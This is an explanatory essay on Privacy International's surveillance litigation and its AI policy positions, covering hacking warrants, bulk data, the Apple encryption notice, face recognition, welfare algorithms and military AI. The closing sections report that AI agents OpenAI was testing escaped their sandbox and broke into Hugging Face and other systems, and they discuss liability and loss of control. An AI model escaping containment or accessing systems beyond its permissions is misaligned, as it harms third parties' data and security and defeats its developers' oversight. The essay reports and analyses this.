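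The case then returned to the High Court, which ruled in January 2021 that the general warrants were unlawful under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. By then less was at stake in practice, because the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had given the agencies new hacking powers, including bulk powers, and had created a right of appeal from the tribunal on points of law. The Supreme Court's earlier judgment has mattered more to constitutional law. When ministers wanted to restrict review of a different tribunal in 2022, Parliament passed a far more explicit clause.

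### Can the state collect everyone's communications data?

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, ministers secretly ordered companies to hand it over in bulk to GCHQ and the security service, MI5. The government admitted this only in November 2015, after PI had begun a case about the agencies' bulk collection of data.

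The tribunal asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU privacy law applied when a company passed data to an intelligence agency, since EU treaties leave national security to the member states. In October 2020 the court held that it did, because the law governs how companies handle their customers' data. It also ruled that a state could not require companies to send everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies.

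The same day, in a group of French and Belgian cases, the court ruled that states facing a serious threat to national security could make companies keep everyone's data for a limited time. Together, the two rulings leave governments more room than the first would alone.

In July 2021 the tribunal declared section 94 incompatible with EU law. Privacy International presented this as a finding that secret data capture had been unlawful for more than a decade, although its annual report places section 94 in the wrong Act. The declaration came too late to end the practice, because Britain had left the EU and the 2016 Act had already replaced section 94 with warrants that still allow bulk collection if a judge approves. PI achieved more in France, where it had intervened in the case on data retention and, it reports, the government came under new obligations.

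### Did the government send Apple a secret notice?

In the third case, PI returned to encryption. Under the 2016 Act, the government can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which can require it to remove encryption from a service. The company may not discuss the notice in public. In February 2025, newspapers reported that Apple had received one, aimed at data customers stored on iCloud under Advanced Data Protection, Apple's strongest encryption for stored files. Apple stopped offering that protection to new British users the same month.

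PI, Liberty and two individuals challenged the power and its secrecy, and Apple brought its own claim. The government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. It reportedly withdrew the first notice in September 2025 under American pressure, then issued a second, limited to the UK.

The tribunal had to decide whether the government could keep up that silence. On 19 November 2026 it ordered the government to acknowledge whether it had issued any such notices to Apple. Privacy International's *Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order to Apple* gives two of the reasons. Officials had already admitted the notice to reporters and to the American government, which undermined their claim to secrecy, and they had not produced detailed evidence that an admission would harm national security.

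That reasoning depends partly on the government's own indiscretions, so a ministry that kept its secrets better might still succeed with the same refusal. The victory also isn't PI's alone, since the tribunal is managing PI's claim together with Apple's, and the order came out of a hearing on how to do so. Wilson Palow, speaking for PI, called the result "a major victory for transparency and effective oversight".

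The claimants can now argue about a notice whose existence the government has to acknowledge, but the order does not cancel any notice or restore the encryption. The tribunal still has to decide whether the power itself is lawful, and PI maintains that even a notice confined to Britain would affect Apple's users around the world.

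## How did AI come onto the agenda, and what position has been taken?

PI's dispute with the government over Apple is about access to people's data, while its work on AI began with what companies and governments do with the data they already have. PI uses the term "data exploitation" for the wider problem of companies and governments gathering and using personal data in ways that people cannot see or control. AI can make this worse, PI explains in its introduction to the subject, because it can identify people in supposedly anonymous data and infer sensitive facts they never disclosed.

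PI mostly speaks about AI in its own name. Hosein is responsible for this work as executive director, but his own statements on AI are hard to find. His Plutopia interview, for example, deals with fingerprinting at borders. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on AI in October 2025, PI's director of strategy, Alex Pirlot de Corbion, appeared for the charity. Eliot Bendinelli, who directs its work on corporate exploitation, contributed a comment to Mozilla Foundation's *How AI impacts human rights*. PI's positions are therefore poor evidence of what Hosein believes, and he is not known to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction.

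### From data to a decision

PI was working on AI well before ChatGPT made the subject popular in late 2022. In April 2018 it published *Privacy and Freedom of Expression In the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression. The two rights overlap in public places, since people may stay away from a protest if they expect a camera to identify them there. PI still cites the report's definitions of AI techniques and uses, for example in its *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025). The term "AI" covers everything from spam filters to face recognition, so PI prefers to ask what a particular system does, to whom, where and for what purpose.

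One of its main targets has been Clearview AI, an American company that copied people's photographs from social media into a face recognition database and sold its services to police forces around the world. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the software looks for the closest matches. Anyone who had posted a holiday photograph for friends could appear in the results of a police search. In 2021 PI and other campaign groups complained to data protection regulators in Britain and four other European countries.

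Pirlot de Corbion told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that PI had been "able to get an order" for Clearview to delete the data, including data on people in the UK (transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). This condenses a long dispute, in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, issued the British order and Clearview appealed on the ground that its work for foreign police forces put it outside the ICO's jurisdiction. Outsiders also cannot easily check what the company has deleted, and the photographs are often still online for others to copy.

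Welfare fraud shows how data about a person turns into a decision about them. In 2019 PI found that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, was using an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate. The department has disclosed little about its methods, but a system of this kind typically works as follows:

1. The department collects records of past claims and notes which were fraudulent.
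2. Software looks for patterns that were more common among the fraudulent claims.
3. The software scores each new claim by how closely it fits those patterns.
4. Officials investigate claims that score above a chosen threshold, and may delay, reduce or stop payment.

The score is an inference about the claimant, and it may be based only on their resemblance to other people. Even a fairly accurate system can flag many honest people, because most claimants are honest. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people under investigation will have done nothing wrong. A higher threshold would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud.

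Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the committee that a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews. She did not say how many it had flagged correctly, so the error rate cannot be calculated from her figure. PI also points to evidence of bias in a DWP system for vetting universal credit claims, over which a disability group took legal action. In 2024 the department announced it would explore using algorithms to scan millions of bank accounts.

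The department's best defence is that a flag only starts a review and that an official makes the decision. This protects claimants if the official has the time and information to disagree with the software. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK was doubtful, telling the committee that these systems produce probabilities but the people who act on them treat them as certainties. A claimant who doesn't know about the score can hardly challenge it either.

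The law on such decisions has since become more permissive. It used to let software alone make significant decisions only in a few situations. New rules replaced that restriction on 5 February 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* records, and they rely more on people's right to contest a decision afterwards. Privacy International objects in *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, from September 2026, that this moves the burden from the organisation using the software to the person affected.

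### Can generative AI respect people's data rights?

Under UK data protection law, people can ask to see the data an organisation holds about them, correct it, object to its use and, in some cases, have it erased. In an ordinary database, staff can find the person's record and change it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, contain no such record. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word. Any information the model retains about a person is spread across many of those numbers and mixed with everything else.

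A large language model can reproduce personal details from its training text, a fault that Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* calls regurgitation. A developer can stop a chatbot from answering questions about someone, but this hides the data without erasing it. Retraining the model from scratch without that person's data would be more reliable, but far too expensive to repeat for every erasure request.

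When the ICO consulted on the problem in 2024, PI told it that the major generative AI models could not uphold people's rights under UK law, and that innovation was no excuse for permitting technology with this defect.

More than two years later, the ICO had accepted much of the diagnosis but not the remedy. In October 2026 it announced that ten large developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The commitments include explaining more clearly how the companies train models on personal data. But the ICO accepted that nobody had worked out how to remove a person's details from a trained model, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*. It raised the limits of the law with the government and left the models on the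 market.

### What PI got wrong and right about the hype

In June 2024 PI published *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has*. PI began by asking whether the hype was fading, and pointed to disappointing AI assistants and executives who struggled to justify their spending. It expected a "muddy middle ground", not a collapse. It thought generative AI had real uses in programming, companionship and medical research, but doubted that a merely useful product could pay for itself through subscriptions.

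The doubts about the technology soon became outdated. By July 2025, OpenAI had launched an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It could browse the web and work through a user's email and calendar. A year later, agents could break into other companies' computers. Governments were also spending heavily. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) cites a British commitment of £1 billion to AI infrastructure.

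PI's argument about how companies would fund chatbots has held up better. "Surveillance capitalism", a term popularised by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, describes businesses that collect data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. PI reasoned that chatbots were expensive to run, that consumer technology companies had usually covered such costs with advertising, and that targeted advertising would give companies a reason to collect still more data. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

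Agents strengthen that incentive because they become more useful as they gain access to more of a person's life. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, PI examined OpenAI's promise that "you're always in control". It noted some real protections: the agent asked for confirmation before important actions, and users could delete their browsing data. But OpenAI left users to decide how much access was safe, and for ordinary accounts it turned on a setting that allowed training on their data. PI wanted that setting off unless the user chose it, which OpenAI could have done without changing the agent.

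### Treating AI as ordinary technology

PI set out its broadest position in the August 2025 submission to the human rights committee. It wrote that in more than thirty years it had never seen the UK deploy a technology with "this level of abandon". It gave MPs and peers three recommendations, on the law, dependence and the circumstances of use.

PI asked the committee to treat AI like any other technology under the law. It argued that human rights and data protection law still apply to new inventions, and that a company cannot excuse a breach by saying that compliance is technically hard. PI also rejected the common complaint that technology moves too fast for the law. It pointed out that ministers had moved quickly when they wanted to weaken Apple's encryption, and argued that delay in regulating AI was a choice.

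PI still thinks existing law is insufficient. Police and intelligence agencies have exemptions from data protection law, which covers only data about identifiable people. A system could use anonymous statistics to make decisions that harm a whole neighbourhood. PI therefore wanted new legislation to build on existing rights, with independent oversight and public assessments of a system's effects before and after its introduction. It criticised the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan for making no direct reference to human rights and for promising to protect "UK citizens", when human rights law protects everyone in the country.

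The recommendation on dependence treats AI as infrastructure that public services may be unable to give up once they rely on it. PI's best example comes from outside AI. In May 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, justified keeping Fujitsu as a supplier by saying that its applications ran in Fujitsu's own data centres, where no other contractor could take over. Fujitsu had supplied Horizon, the accounting system at the centre of the Post Office scandal. PI asked whether the government could really stop using Amazon, which hosts data for the intelligence agencies, or Palantir, an American data analysis company that works for the health service. The comparison is fair because the difficulty comes from moving data and replacing lost expertise, whatever the software does.

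PI also asked the committee to judge AI by its use and to consider the people it affects. PI wants some uses banned, and its September 2026 response to the government lists live biometric identification, sentiment analysis and the prediction of behaviour. "Prediction of behaviour" would need a careful definition, because a bank that blocks a suspicious card payment is also predicting behaviour.

PI's position on generative AI is harder to reconcile with this approach. The submission repeats the argument that no generative model developed so far can be deployed in a way that protects human rights. That argument rejects a whole class of technology because of how developers build it, whether a doctor or a police force uses it. PI could defend the exception by saying that the harm occurs in training, before anyone has chosen a use, but it would then have to accept that use is not the only test.

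### Military technology in civilian life

Privacy International (PI) focused for much of 2025 on companies that sell to both armies and civilian authorities. *Blurring the Line*, published that September, argued that military AI systems depend on constant monitoring. To pick out a suspicious person, the software needs a picture of normal behaviour, which requires data on everybody. PI cited reports that an Israeli system called Lavender had at one stage flagged up to 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of perceived links with Hamas.

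PI is concerned that the same methods, and sometimes the same products, are then used at home. The submission gives an example from London, where Waltham Forest Council reportedly used face recognition from AnyVision, a company whose technology Israel had used at checkpoints in the occupied Palestinian territories. The shared supplier does not prove that the council used the software in the same way, but it gives residents a reason to ask whether it did. In November 2025 PI and the research group Corporate Watch began a series tracing the ownership and public funding of ten such companies. Privacy International's *Investigating dual-use technology and the darker side of innovation* introduces the series.

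Large AI developers also work for armed forces, and according to PI the industry has offered such services openly since 2023. In early 2026 OpenAI amended a contract with the US military to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. PI objected in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* that such promises leave out everyone else, although these companies have users all over the world.

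PI has also written about intelligence agencies' use of AI. The American security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* (2026) that mass spying has always required people to read and listen, and that AI removes this limit because it can summarise and sort millions of conversations. PI reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), writing that AI might change surveillance as much as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. PI had to rely on indirect evidence from leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, and it is careful to say what agencies "appear" to be doing.

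### Who answers for an AI agent?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of organisations including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Privacy International responded on 7 October with *When AI agents act outside their remit*, which examines what happens when an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody intended, what this means for the security of other people's data, and who should and can be held to account.

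The word "can" matters because the answer depends on the law in question. PI notes that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Software cannot stand trial, so a prosecutor would have to find a person with that knowledge. That would be hard, because OpenAI had not authorised the break-ins and apparently had not anticipated them.

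Data protection law has less of a gap here. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that a company must still report a breach of personal data when no human attacked it. The ICO took the same position the day after PI's article, saying that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely's *AI agents* (2026) reports that the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's own AI Security Institute, but had found nobody in breach. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that important gaps remain in liability more broadly, especially for the companies that develop the models.

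### Is "ordinary technology" still the right description?

Some of PI's allies have been more cautious about the phrase. Ruiz Diaz told the committee that Amnesty was "not saying that this is just normal technology", and mentioned AI's greater autonomy. The ICO took a middle view in January 2026, when its *Data protection and privacy risks* found that agents mostly raise familiar problems but could worsen them or create new ones.

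The harder challenge comes from people who worry about loss of control, meaning AI systems acting in ways their developers cannot predict or stop. Legal liability works largely by giving people a reason to be careful, so it does much less when careful people cannot control the thing they are responsible for. OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, so the threat of a penalty could not have led anyone at OpenAI to intervene during it. PI itself wrote that the episode was increasingly difficult to dismiss as a freak failure, since similar behaviour had come to light at Anthropic, Meta and Amazon and in British government tests. Identifying the responsible company would do little to help if a more capable agent did irreversible damage.

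PI could reasonably reply that "ordinary" describes who must answer for a technology, not how dangerous it is. Aircraft and medicines are ordinary technologies in this sense, and regulators demand evidence of safety before allowing their use. PI's submission already calls for assessments from the design stage onwards, and for organisations to stop using systems whose risks they cannot deal with. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also uses the phrase "normal technology", but in the Poets & Thinkers podcast episode *AI as Normal Technology*, the phrase accompanies scepticism about superintelligence. PI's legal argument does not depend on that scepticism and would still apply if AI became far more capable.

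Talk of rogue machines could also let companies escape blame. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how critics scolded the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for calling groups of the agents "civilizations" because they thought the word drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security. Fortune's writer accepted their point about accountability but thought the metaphor helped people without technical knowledge see why the attack was alarming.

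However, one weakness of the comparison with aircraft is that engineers can test an aircraft without expecting it to leave the test site by itself, whereas OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. Rules that take effect when a product goes on sale would have come too late. PI's submission extends responsibility to development, but its proposals there concern necessity, human rights and data security. It does not explain how a developer should contain a capable agent, or what evidence should make the developer halt a test. PI's view therefore answers the question of who is responsible better than the question of how to keep control, both of which its October article raised.
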